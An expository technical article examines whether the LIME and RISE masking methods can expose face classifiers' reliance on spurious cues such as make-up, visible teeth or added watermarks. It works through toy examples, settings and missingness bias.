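# Whether LIME and RISE can reveal that a face classifier relies on spurious features

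## Spurious facial features and what an explanation is asked to reveal

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a score for how strongly the picture fits that label. Face classifiers label properties of a face, such as whether the person is smiling, which emotion the expression suggests, or how old the person looks. Developers train these classifiers on thousands of photographs that people have labelled, rather than writing the rules by hand. Training adjusts a neural network until its output matches the labels. The result can be very accurate, but its rules are spread across millions of numbers, and no one can tell from those numbers which parts of a picture matter.

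A heatmap is one attempt to fill that gap. It is an image the size of the photograph that scores each part for its supposed importance to the classifier's output, and software usually lays it over the photograph in colour. Researchers also call it a saliency map or an attribution map. LIME and RISE both make heatmaps by repeatedly hiding parts of the photograph and recording how the classifier's score changes, so they need no access to the network's internals. People who use them hope to catch a classifier that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. For faces, whether they can depends on what the wrong reason is and what they expect the heatmap to show.

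### A smile classifier and its shortcuts

Smile detection is a convenient running example because almost everyone knows what the right evidence is. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect smiles on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes such as smiling, lipstick and heavy make-up. The network was right about 89% of the time, with similar accuracy on faces with heavy make-up (90.2%) and without it (88.7%), but its errors differed between the two groups. Among people who were not smiling, it reported a smile for 19.0% of those with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without. It missed 4.1% of real smiles on faces with heavy make-up and 9.8% on the others. One would expect this pattern if the network treated make-up as weak evidence of a smile, although the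 two groups may differ in other ways too.

A cue of this sort is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. A classifier that relies on one has learned a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. People also use "shortcut" for the cue itself. In the paper's toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, and the network learns the positions instead of the shapes. New pictures with the same layout cannot expose this, because position and shape both give the right answer on all of them. The network's accuracy falls to chance only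 when the researchers move the shapes. Ordinary test photographs have the same weakness, because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, which then share the same coincidences.

Many facial features happen to correlate with the label a classifier is trained to predict. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) recorded whether teeth were visible in 3,500 photographs from AffectNet, a large collection of facial expressions, with 500 for each of seven expressions. Teeth showed in 378 of the happy faces and 112 of the neutral ones. A rule that checked only for teeth would therefore correctly sort 766 of these 1,000 faces as happy or neutral. It would also call 329 of the 500 frightened faces happy.

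### Where the wrong cue can sit

Some spurious features lie outside the face, in the background or in a mark added to the picture. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) added a watermark to the bottom right corner of every CelebA photograph they used, making it bold on most smiling faces and faint on most of the others. The network they trained learned to use the watermark. They made their heatmaps with a method that traces the score back through the network's layers, not with LIME or RISE. The heatmaps mark the watermark clearly, and on some smiling faces the network seems to have ignored the mouth. This kind of spurious feature is the easiest to spot with a heatmap, because nothing in the corner of a photograph can bear on a smile, so a red patch there is obviously wrong. The same was true of snow in the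 LIME inventors' example of a classifier that used it to recognise wolves.

Other spurious features lie in regions that a classifier can legitimately use. Teeth and lipstick are in the mouth region, and mascara is at the eyes. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (2017), which examines gender prediction from iris texture, concludes that when a dataset contains mascara, it is hard to know how much a classifier learns from the iris and how much from the make-up. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) also identifies lip and eye make-up as strong predictors of a "female" label. Such features are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones even with a perfectly accurate heatmap, because the mouth should be highlighted both for a smile classifier that uses the curve of the lips and for one that uses lipstick.

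Some features, such as lighting, sharpness and traces of file compression, belong to the whole picture and have no specific location. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from training a detector for AI-generated product photographs. The genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. On held-out pictures, the detector scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect. After the researchers converted the generated pictures to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. Most of the detector's apparent skill had come from recognising the file format. The researchers had discarded every photograph with a face in it, so this is not evidence about face classifiers, but a face dataset that takes its smiling and unsmiling pictures from different websites could have the same flaw.

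A heatmap has no obvious way to show such a cue. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study with animal photographs and a different heatmap method, points out that colour and contrast do not belong to individual pixels, and that a heatmap may draw attention away from them by highlighting something else. Other kinds of explanation can also miss such cues. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), researchers planted a brightness artefact in chest X-rays, and pictures meant to illustrate the network's internal concepts did not reveal it.

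Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted blur, brightness changes, hue shifts, noise and watermarks in bird photographs. They restricted each change to part of the image so that a correct heatmap would exist. Even so, a heatmap that correctly marked a slightly blurred patch of background could puzzle the viewer, because nothing in the patch stands out.

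### Why the task decides what is spurious

Whether a facial feature is spurious depends on what the classifier is meant to predict. Lipstick is spurious for a smile classifier, but CelebA also has a lipstick label, and a classifier trained on the same photographs to predict that label should use lip colour. The shape of the mouth is proper evidence of a smile but poor evidence of a person's age. Denton and colleagues also separate smiling from happiness, because inferring an emotion from an expression needs its own justification. Anyone who doubts that inference could question a happiness detector that relies on the shape of the mouth, even if it detects smiles flawlessly.

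Whether a facial feature is spurious can't be calculated from the pixels. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, call a signal spurious if it encodes the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data, and they leave that judgment to domain experts. Researchers disagree on the grounds for it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. The rest judged a correlation by what it does. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation fails on new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason.

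These grounds can lead to different conclusions about the same feature, such as visible teeth. A classifier that detects smiles by visible teeth fails on smiles with closed lips, so it generalises badly. The relevance of teeth is debatable, since they are part of many smiles. By the human standard they may not be spurious at all, since Tsangko and colleagues cite psychological studies in which open-mouthed smiles looked more positive to observers. The harm depends on the use, because mistakes matter less in a camera that waits for a grin than in a mental-health tool. A heatmap can at most show where a feature is, so the person reading it needs knowledge of the task to judge whether the feature is spurious.

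### Faithful and plausible heatmaps

A heatmap is faithful if it matches what the classifier uses, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. These two standards are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction in this form for natural language processing, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but it applies unchanged to images.

If a smile classifier responded only to the watermark in the bottom right corner, a correct heatmap would highlight that corner, but it would look like a malfunction. A program that coloured the mouth red in each photograph without consulting the classifier would produce plausible but entirely unfaithful heatmaps. Most viewers would accept them because a smile detector ought to use the mouth. If the developers then removed the watermarks and retrained the classifier, and it did come to use the mouth, the program would produce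 the same heatmaps as before, but they would now happen to be accurate.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human opinion out of any measure of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by eye whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the classifier and would not need the explanation. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter, and think this claim must be tested. They also think the test should measure how faithful an explanation is rather than give a yes or no, since any explanation simplifies the network and will be wrong somewhere. The right test remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot directly observe how language models make decisions and have to rely on substitutes, each with its own assumptions.

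### Four questions for a heatmap

The question "Can a heatmap reveal a shortcut?" is too vague to test, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different questions. Splitting it into narrower questions helps.

Testing whether a heatmap reveals a shortcut requires a classifier known to use that shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues take pictures that lack the spurious signal and that the classifier does not assign to the class linked with it. They add the signal and count how many pictures switch to that class. If more than 85% switch, they treat the classifier as reliant on the signal; if fewer than 10% do, they treat it as normal. Zhou and colleagues score a heatmap by summing its absolute values inside the altered region and dividing by the total over the whole image. If the altered region is a watermark and the classifier depends on it alone, the ratio should be close to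 1 however small the watermark is. A random heatmap would score only the watermark's share of the image area, perhaps 0.03.

A good score on that test means little until we know whether the heatmap leaves the watermark unmarked when the classifier ignores it. Watermarks are crisp and high-contrast, so a method that marked such objects regardless of the classifier would also score well. Adebayo and colleagues therefore run the same watermarked pictures through a normal classifier and compare the heatmaps. Suppose a method marks the watermark for 90% of the classifiers that use it and 60% of those that don't. A marked watermark would then raise the odds that a classifier uses it by a factor of only 1.5. If the method marked the watermark for just 5% of the classifiers that don't use it, the factor would be 18.

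Both of these tests assume that somebody knows about the watermark. An auditor who receives a finished classifier usually does not, so it matters whether a person would notice the shortcut without a hint. Delzer and Bender warn that heatmaps can look valid for a classifier with a shortcut because the pictures lack the cue, and that an auditor without prior knowledge would have to inspect a great many pictures. Adebayo and colleagues measure this problem by comparing heatmaps from classifiers that rely on a shortcut with heatmaps from normal classifiers, using pictures without the cue. The more alike the heatmaps look, the less reason an auditor has to be suspicious. Testing whether people notice the shortcut requires an experiment with people, but such experiments can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights sensible words when the model is right and punctuation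 marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model produced its answers.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a limitation of heatmaps as the difference between "where" and "what": a heatmap shows which part of a face matters to a model, but people have to guess what in that part matters. In *Explainable Facial Expression Recognition for People with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024), LIME and RISE heatmaps of two expression networks mainly highlight the mouth for "happy", "usually showing teeth". The same heatmaps would fit a network that used the lip corners, the teeth or the dark gap between the lips. Identifying the cue takes a further step. In *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), the heatmap of a gender classifier highlighted the corners of the eyes, which suggested make-up, but checking this required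 collecting photographs of people with and without it.

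## How LIME and RISE turn masked faces into heatmaps

LIME and RISE usually run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times on a single photograph, each time with different parts hidden. If the score for "smiling" tends to be high when the mouth is visible and low when it isn't, the mouth gets a high value in the heatmap.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and RISE, within one framework. Each method is defined by how it removes part of the input, which output it measures, and how it reduces the results to one number per part. LIME and RISE are similar in the first two respects, since both paint over regions and measure the score for a single label. They differ in how they divide the photograph and how they calculate the final numbers. The calculation matters because a photograph cut into 60 pieces has more than 10¹⁸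 masked versions, too many to test, so both methods summarise a random sample.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). LIME first divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. By default it uses the quickshift algorithm, which groups pixels by colour and position. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports an average of about 60 superpixels per image in a collection of everyday photographs. On a face, the lips might form one or two superpixels and a plain wall behind the head a single large one. Because the boundaries follow colour, a superpixel can also include half a lip and part of the chin. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so it can't show anything smaller than a superpixel.

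The software then makes masked copies of the image, 1,000 by default. In each copy, every superpixel has a 50% chance of being replaced with a fill, which is the superpixel's own average colour unless the user chooses a fixed colour such as grey or black. The classifier scores each copy. The results form a table with one row per copy, which records a one for each superpixel kept, a zero for each one replaced, and the classifier's score.

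Copies that resemble the original count for more. In the default version described by Garreau and Mardaoui, copy i gets the weight

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²), where Dᵢ = 1 − √(share of superpixels still visible)

and ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25. A copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden has a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden 0.50, and one with nine-tenths hidden 0.02.

The "local" in LIME's name refers to this weighting, but the weights have less effect than these figures suggest. If each of 100 superpixels has a 50% chance of being hidden, nearly every copy has between 40 and 60 hidden, and practically none has only a few hidden. LIME's explanation of a face is therefore based almost entirely on copies with about half the picture covered. Ribeiro and colleagues originally described a different sampling scheme, which first picks at random how many superpixels to keep and would produce many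 more nearly complete faces.

In the last computing step, the software fits a linear model to the table. It looks for the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the classifier's score for copy i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible in that copy and 0 if it is hidden. The second term discourages large coefficients, but with 1,000 copies it has little effect. Each βⱼ estimates how much the score rises when superpixel j goes from hidden to visible.

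LIME's display usually highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui give five as the usual number, while Ribeiro and colleagues highlighted up to ten and greyed out the rest of the picture. A viewer who sees five highlighted patches can't tell whether the sixth coefficient was almost as large as the fifth, or whether the fifth was barely above zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues noted two limits of their own method, LIME. Superpixels can't represent a whole-picture cue, such as the sepia tone that leads a model to label a photograph "retro". And if the classifier is strongly non-linear for images similar to the photograph, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

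### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that superpixels may not match the regions a classifier uses. Their method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, chooses what to hide without looking at the picture. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it goes as follows:

1. Draw a grid of seven by seven cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which turns the steps between cells into gradual slopes.
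3. Cut a 224-by-224 window out of the enlarged grid, shifted by a random amount of up to one cell (32 pixels) in each direction.
4. Multiply the photograph by this mask. A mask value of 1 leaves a pixel alone, 0 turns it black, and anything in between dims it.
5. Record the classifier's score, and start again with a new grid.

The masks use a coarse grid because, if the software switched single pixels on and off, tiny changes might make the score jump about. The grid also reduces the number of possible masks from 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ to 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. The random shift stops the cell boundaries from falling in the same places every time.

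The heatmap is an average of the masks in which each mask counts in proportion to the score it produced. For a pixel x,

S(x) = (1 / pN) Σᵢ yᵢ Mᵢ(x)

where N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(x) is the value of mask i at that pixel, yᵢ is the score for the masked photograph and p is the probability of keeping a cell. Apart from the blurring, S(x) estimates the classifier's average score over all the copies in which pixel x is visible.

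Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, both standard networks, so RISE needs several times as many queries as LIME. Each label has its own map. In one of their examples, ResNet50 detects a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep.

The grid limits the detail in RISE maps, even though they look smooth. If the mouth in a 224-pixel portrait is 20 pixels high, a cell is taller than the mouth, so most masks that darken the teeth also darken the lips. A RISE map can locate evidence around the mouth but will rarely separate teeth from lipstick. LIME can separate them if quickshift happens to draw a boundary between them.

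### The settings vary between programs

Two people who run LIME may be using quite different settings. OpenXAIProject's *Lime* documents a default of 25 masked copies, so any photograph with more than 25 segments leaves the regression with more unknowns than measurements. In R, tidymodels sets 50 superpixels, 1,000 copies and a grey fill. DIANNA's *lime_image* sets 5,000 copies and a bandwidth of 25, a hundred times the usual value. At that bandwidth, even a fully masked copy keeps 99.9% of full weight, so the proximity weighting has almost no effect.

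RISE varies less between implementations than LIME does. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* defaults to 8,000 masks and a 7×7 grid. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* defaults to 1,000 masks and an 8×8 grid, and by default it tunes the share of the picture that each mask keeps.

### A toy face with four regions

A small example shows what the two formulas compute. Suppose a face photograph has four regions (eyes, mouth, hair and background), and a classifier's smile score is

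0.1 + 0.7 × mouth + 0.1 × eyes

where each word stands for 1 if that region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The whole face scores 0.9. The classifier ignores the hair and the background. Each region stays visible with probability 1/2, and the masks have hard edges.

LIME without proximity weights recovers the rule exactly because the rule is a linear model, with weights of 0.7 for the mouth, 0.1 for the eyes and 0 for the other two regions. RISE instead gives each region the average score when that region is visible. When the mouth is visible, the score is 0.8, plus 0.1 in the half of cases where the eyes are visible too, so the average is 0.85. When the eyes are visible, the score is 0.2, plus 0.7 in the half of cases where the mouth is visible too, so the average is 0.55. When the background is visible, the average is 0.1 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.50.

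| Region | LIME, unweighted | RISE (average score when visible) | Average score when hidden | Visible minus hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Eyes | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Hair | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

RISE gives the background a value of 0.50 even though the classifier never uses it. That is nearly as high as the value for the eyes, which the classifier does use, so anyone who judged by the value alone would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background. The 0.50 is the classifier's average score over all the masked copies, and every region's value includes it.

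Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, found this problem with real networks. The values in one of their RISE maps ran from 0.016 to 0.023, and those in another from 0.375 to 0.550, so no single threshold could separate important pixels from irrelevant ones. They correct this by subtracting the average score when a pixel is hidden from the average when it is visible. The correction needs no extra queries, because it only replaces the factor Mᵢ(x)/p in the formula with (Mᵢ(x) − p)/(p(1 − p)). They prove that a pixel whose presence never affects the score then gets a value of zero. On the toy face, this debiased RISE agrees with unweighted LIME in every region. Some software, including xaitk-saliency's *RISEStack*, applies the correction by default.

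Many heatmaps also hide the offset by stretching the colours so that the lowest value is always blue and the highest always red. This works well enough on the toy face, where the background turns blue, but it discards the size of the differences. If a classifier gave the same score to every masked copy, random variation in the masks would still give some pixels slightly higher values than others, and the stretched map would have a red patch somewhere.

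That random variation can change which region scores higher. In the toy example, the true gap between the eyes and the background is 0.05. With 1,000 masks, the RISE estimate of this gap has a standard error of about 0.027, so the background will sometimes score higher than the eyes. With 4,000 masks, the error falls to 0.014. The mouth, with a gap of 0.35, stands out clearly in either case. Petsiuk and colleagues show several noisy maps among their failures and partly attribute the noise to the limited number of masks. This noise alone makes a weak shortcut harder to see in a RISE map than a strong one.

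### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME fits a linear model even to real networks, which don't add up regions as neatly as the toy classifier does. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of masked copies grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend on the classifier, the photograph and LIME's settings. Their proof isn't a practical guide to how many copies are enough, because the number it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and contains a factor that is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default bandwidth.

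The fixed values have a simple form when the proximity weights are equal:

βⱼ = (average score when superpixel j is visible) − (average score when it is hidden)

This is the last column of the toy table. Covert and colleagues point out that this quantity has long been known in the study of voting as the Banzhaf value. It measures how much a voter adds to a coalition, averaged over every coalition the others could form. They also note that RISE computes only the first of the two averages, which causes its offset.

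One consequence of the theory for faces is that LIME can understate the importance of a feature that spreads over several superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that responds only if every part of a shape is visible. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If it straddles p superpixels, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, however little of the shape falls inside it. So if a classifier needs to see the whole mouth and quickshift has cut the mouth into four superpixels, each gets about 0.125. If another classifier needs to see the whole of a watermark that fits inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets 1. The watermark then looks eight times as important as any piece of the mouth, even though the two classifiers depend equally on their cues. This makes small added marks easier to detect, but it can make a legitimate feature look weak.

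LIME's default fill can also hide a classifier's reliance on colour. For a classifier that computes a weighted sum of pixel values, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the classifier's weight times the difference between the pixel and its fill. Suppose the classifier detects lipstick by adding up the redness of the lips, with the same weight for every pixel, and the lips form one superpixel. The default fill replaces the lips with their own average colour, so their total redness and the classifier's score stay the same, and LIME gives the lips a coefficient of zero. The heatmap would then show no sign that the classifier relies on lipstick, whereas a black fill would reveal it. Real networks are not simple sums, but Garreau and Mardaoui draw the same warning from their general formula, that an important superpixel can score near zero if the fill resembles what it replaces.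 RISE has a corresponding weakness with dark regions, since dimming black hair to black changes very little.

Hatakeyama and colleagues used this dependence on the fill. Their extension of RISE fills the masked regions with several colours and produces a map for each colour, showing where changing to that colour would raise or lower the score. They tested it on traffic signs and everyday objects. For a face, such maps might help distinguish the effect of lip colour from that of lip shape.

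### Mouth or eyes, mouth and eyes

The toy classifier so far treats the mouth and eyes as separate contributions. Two other classifiers combine them. The first gives a score of 1 if the mouth OR the eyes are visible, and 0 if both are hidden. The second gives a score of 1 only if the mouth AND the eyes are visible. Both classifiers give the whole face a score of 1.

| Quantity | Mouth OR eyes | Mouth AND eyes |
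|---|---|---|
| Unweighted LIME, mouth | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unweighted LIME, eyes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RISE, mouth and eyes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| RISE, hair and background | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| RISE rescaled from 0 to 1, mouth and eyes | 1 | 1 |
| RISE rescaled from 0 to 1, hair and background | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in score when only the mouth is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in score when only the mouth is shown | 1 | 0 |

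LIME gives identical coefficients for the two classifiers, and their RISE maps are identical after the software rescales the colours. But hiding only the mouth doesn't change the first classifier's output, while it drops the second's from 1 to 0.

The match comes from averaging. In the OR classifier, the mouth adds nothing when the eyes are visible and adds 1 when they are hidden. In the AND classifier, it is the other way round. The eyes are visible in half the copies, so the mouth adds 0.5 on average in both classifiers.

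LIME's proximity weights favour copies in which most of the face is visible, which helps distinguish the AND case from the OR case when there are only four regions. At the default bandwidth, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula gives the mouth 0.69 in the AND case and 0.31 in the OR case. With 100 superpixels, the figures are about 0.51 and 0.49, and sampling noise would easily hide the difference. Covert and colleagues show that LIME can separate the two cases if the weights are zero for every copy with more than one region hidden. A region's coefficient is then the fall in score when that region alone is hidden, which is 0 for OR and 1 for AND.

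LIME's usual display leaves out how well the linear model fits the scores. For the whole face, the model predicts 1.25 in the OR case and 0.75 in the AND case, when the true score is 1 in both. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. The linear model accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the scores in both cases, compared with all of it for the additive toy face. From a poor fit, a user could therefore learn that regions interact, but not how.

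The claim that a classifier "relies on the mouth" could mean that it can't detect a smile without the mouth, which is true only of the AND classifier, or that the mouth alone is enough, which is true only of the OR classifier. A red mouth in a heatmap supports only the weaker claim that, across random maskings of this photograph, the score is higher on average when the mouth is visible.

The difference matters in practice when one of the two regions contains a shortcut. Suppose the regions are the mouth and a watermark instead of the mouth and the eyes, and an unsmiling mouth affects the classifier in the same way as a hidden one. A classifier that accepts a smile OR a watermark will call unsmiling people happy whenever their photograph has the mark, while one that requires a smile AND a watermark will miss every smile in an unmarked photograph. On a smiling face with a watermark, the two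 produce the same heatmap. An auditor who hid only the watermark would wrongly conclude that the OR classifier doesn't use it, because the score wouldn't change, whereas LIME would give the mark 0.5. So hiding one region at a time isn't always better. Covert and colleagues make the general point that this method can give near-zero values to a group of features that duplicate one another, even when the group is essential.

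Heatmaps of other photographs would distinguish the two classifiers. On an unsmiling face with a watermark, LIME would give the watermark a coefficient of 1 for the OR classifier, and the AND classifier's heatmap would be blank. But an auditor may find few such photographs if the watermark appears almost only on smiling faces.

### Gradient methods

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from gradient methods, which need access to the network's internals. A gradient measures how fast the score would change if a pixel, or a value inside the network, changed very slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, without any masking. Grad-CAM, the best-known of these methods for images, uses the network's internal feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurs. It weights each map by the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, then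 adds the weighted maps together. Integrated gradients, also common, averages the pixel gradients along a gradual fade between the photograph and a blank or blurred version, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. The averaging helps because, as Garreau and Mardaoui illustrate, the gradient at the photograph can be close to zero when the network is very confident, even for pixels that matter. Hatakeyama and colleagues cite experiments in which some gradient maps hardly depended on the network's learned weights and acted more like edge detectors, and they expect masking methods to be more faithful. Garreau and Mardaoui found, however, that for smooth classifiers, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. With three large networks on everyday photographs, the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels was 0.35 to 0.43,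 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and chance gives about 0.05. This means they shared roughly three superpixels out of five, so a result about a gradient method is relevant to LIME but doesn't replace a test of LIME.

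## Ways a convincing heatmap can misrepresent the classifier

LIME and RISE measure how a classifier scores faces with pieces missing, but an auditor wants to know how it treats whole faces. The two can differ, partly because whatever covers the missing pieces can itself affect the score.

### Reactions to the mask itself

When LIME and RISE hide regions of a photograph, they have to fill them with other pixels. Ordinary photographs of faces rarely contain black squares, so the score of a classifier trained on such photographs may depend on the squares as well as on what is still visible. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls this distortion missingness bias.

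Researchers tested how masking affects the ResNet-50 network by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday pictures. With a quarter of each picture covered, the network's predictions already had little to do with the subject. With half covered, most fell under a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers covered the least important squares first, which suggests that the black squares did more damage than the loss of evidence. LIME's masked copies usually hide about half the picture, well within the range where these errors occurred. Filling the squares with an average or random colour gave much the same result. Blurring did less harm, but a person could still roughly tell what a fully blurred picture showed, so blurring had not really removed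 the evidence.

Jain and colleagues then made LIME maps of the same network, using the squares as segments and eight different fill colours. For each pair of colours, they compared the squares that LIME ranked highest. The overlap was barely greater than between random selections, even though the network was the same every time. The eight colours were black, white and fully saturated hues, and maps made with milder colours might overlap more.

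In a second test, they blacked out LIME's top-ranked squares and counted how often the network's answer changed. They did the same with LIME maps of two other networks and with a random ranking. All four rankings changed the answer at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own LIME map from a random one. This doesn't prove the map was random, because the test, like LIME, blacks out squares, and blacking out almost any squares disrupts this network's output. Even a good map would be hard to tell from a random one. An auditor therefore couldn't rely on the map or the usual test of it for this network with this fill.

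Missingness bias, the change in a classifier's output caused by the fill that hides part of an image, would push a smile classifier towards "smiling" or "not smiling", since those are its only labels. If the fill lowered the smile score by the same amount for every hidden segment, LIME would add that amount to every segment's coefficient and their ranking would not change. The ranking can change when the fill's effect depends on which segment it covers. For example, a black patch over closed lips could look like an open mouth and raise the score.

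RISE maps also depend on the fill used for hidden regions. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE on ImageNet photographs with black, grey, white and blurred fills. Changing the fill changed how many people the map highlighted in a picture of several people, and moved the highlight in a picture of a bird from the left wing to the feet. They also point out that the original RISE experiments applied the mask after preprocessing. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training pictures, hidden regions take on that colour, which is greyish rather than black.

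### Remedies for missingness bias

One remedy is to include black squares in the training images. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the squares blacked out, its own LIME map did better than the other three rankings. But the retrained network is a different classifier, and it may not have the shortcut the auditor is looking for in the original.

Another option is to avoid filling in the hidden areas. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and processes them as a list, so software can leave the hidden squares off the list. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested kept most of its answers when large parts of the picture were removed, and its LIME maps clearly beat random ones. This only helps if the classifier is a transformer and the auditor has access to its internals. It also doesn't suit RISE's soft masks, which can partly hide an area, because each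 square must be either kept or left out.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a cheaper correction called MCal. Their opening example resembles a smile classifier in having two labels: a network that reads brain scans switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant tissue, although the tumour is still visible. MCal leaves the network alone and replaces its raw scores z with

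Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector. It chooses both so that the corrected answer for a masked picture matches the network's original answer for the whole picture. With two labels, there are only six numbers to fit, and the fitting problem has no false optimum to get stuck in. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of the picture hidden.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by how far the mix of predicted labels shifts when they mask the pictures, where zero means no shift. On one of three sets of medical images, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088. For a classifier that splits whole pictures evenly between two labels, 0.170 corresponds to a split of about 78 to 22 on masked pictures, and 0.0088 to about 57 to 43. Filling the masked areas with the average colour gave 0.097 on the same images. A transformer that ignored the masked areas gave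 0.150, a much smaller improvement than this remedy achieved on everyday photographs. Retraining left a bias of between 0.0007 and 0.027 across the three sets, roughly the same range as MCal, but takes far more computing. MCal also brought LIME's top-ranked regions on the brain scans closer to sustaining the classifier's confidence on their own. The tests covered medical images, text and tables, but not faces.

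A steadier mix of predicted labels doesn't guarantee a more faithful heatmap. If a smile classifier outputs a single raw score, the simplest version of MCal can only multiply that score by one constant and add a second. This scales all of LIME's coefficients by the same factor, so a LIME map computed from raw scores ranks the regions as before. The ranking can change if LIME uses probabilities, or if the correction depends on how much of the face is hidden. But adjusting the output can't recover information that the network didn't extract from the visible part of a masked face.

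### Segments and cells larger than the feature

LIME scores whole segments, so its heatmap depends on what each segment contains. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) point out in *LIMEcraft* that automatic superpixel algorithms group pixels without regard to meaning and sometimes put different objects together, especially where objects overlap or the picture is noisy. On a portrait, the algorithm may join a pale cheek to a pale wall, or dark hair to a dark curtain. If the classifier uses the cheek, LIME then highlights the wall as well, and an auditor looking for a background shortcut gets a false alarm.

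The choice of segmentation algorithm can greatly change LIME's explanation of the same classifier. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a network to recognise malaria in pictures of blood cells. On 85 correctly classified infected cells, they compared LIME's top segment with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, LIME's default algorithm, quickshift, scored 0.52, a tuned version of it 0.89, and Compact-Watershed 0.98. The high scores warrant some caution because the researchers tuned the segmentation to maximise this overlap. Agreement with a person's marking also measures how plausible a heatmap is to people rather than how faithfully it reflects the network.

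Hryniewska and colleagues address this problem by letting the user outline regions by hand. Their software then divides each region into smaller segments. An auditor could trace the jawline so that no segment crosses it. This works best for someone who already suspects a particular region, because they have to decide where to draw.

Even well-placed segments can be too large to isolate a small feature. If a face is 160 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel picture, each eye is about 32 pixels wide, because a face is about five eye-widths across. The outer corner of an eye might fill a square of 8 by 8 pixels. A RISE cell is 32 by 32 pixels. If LIME divides the picture into 30 equal segments, each has about 1,670 pixels, the area of a square with 41-pixel sides.

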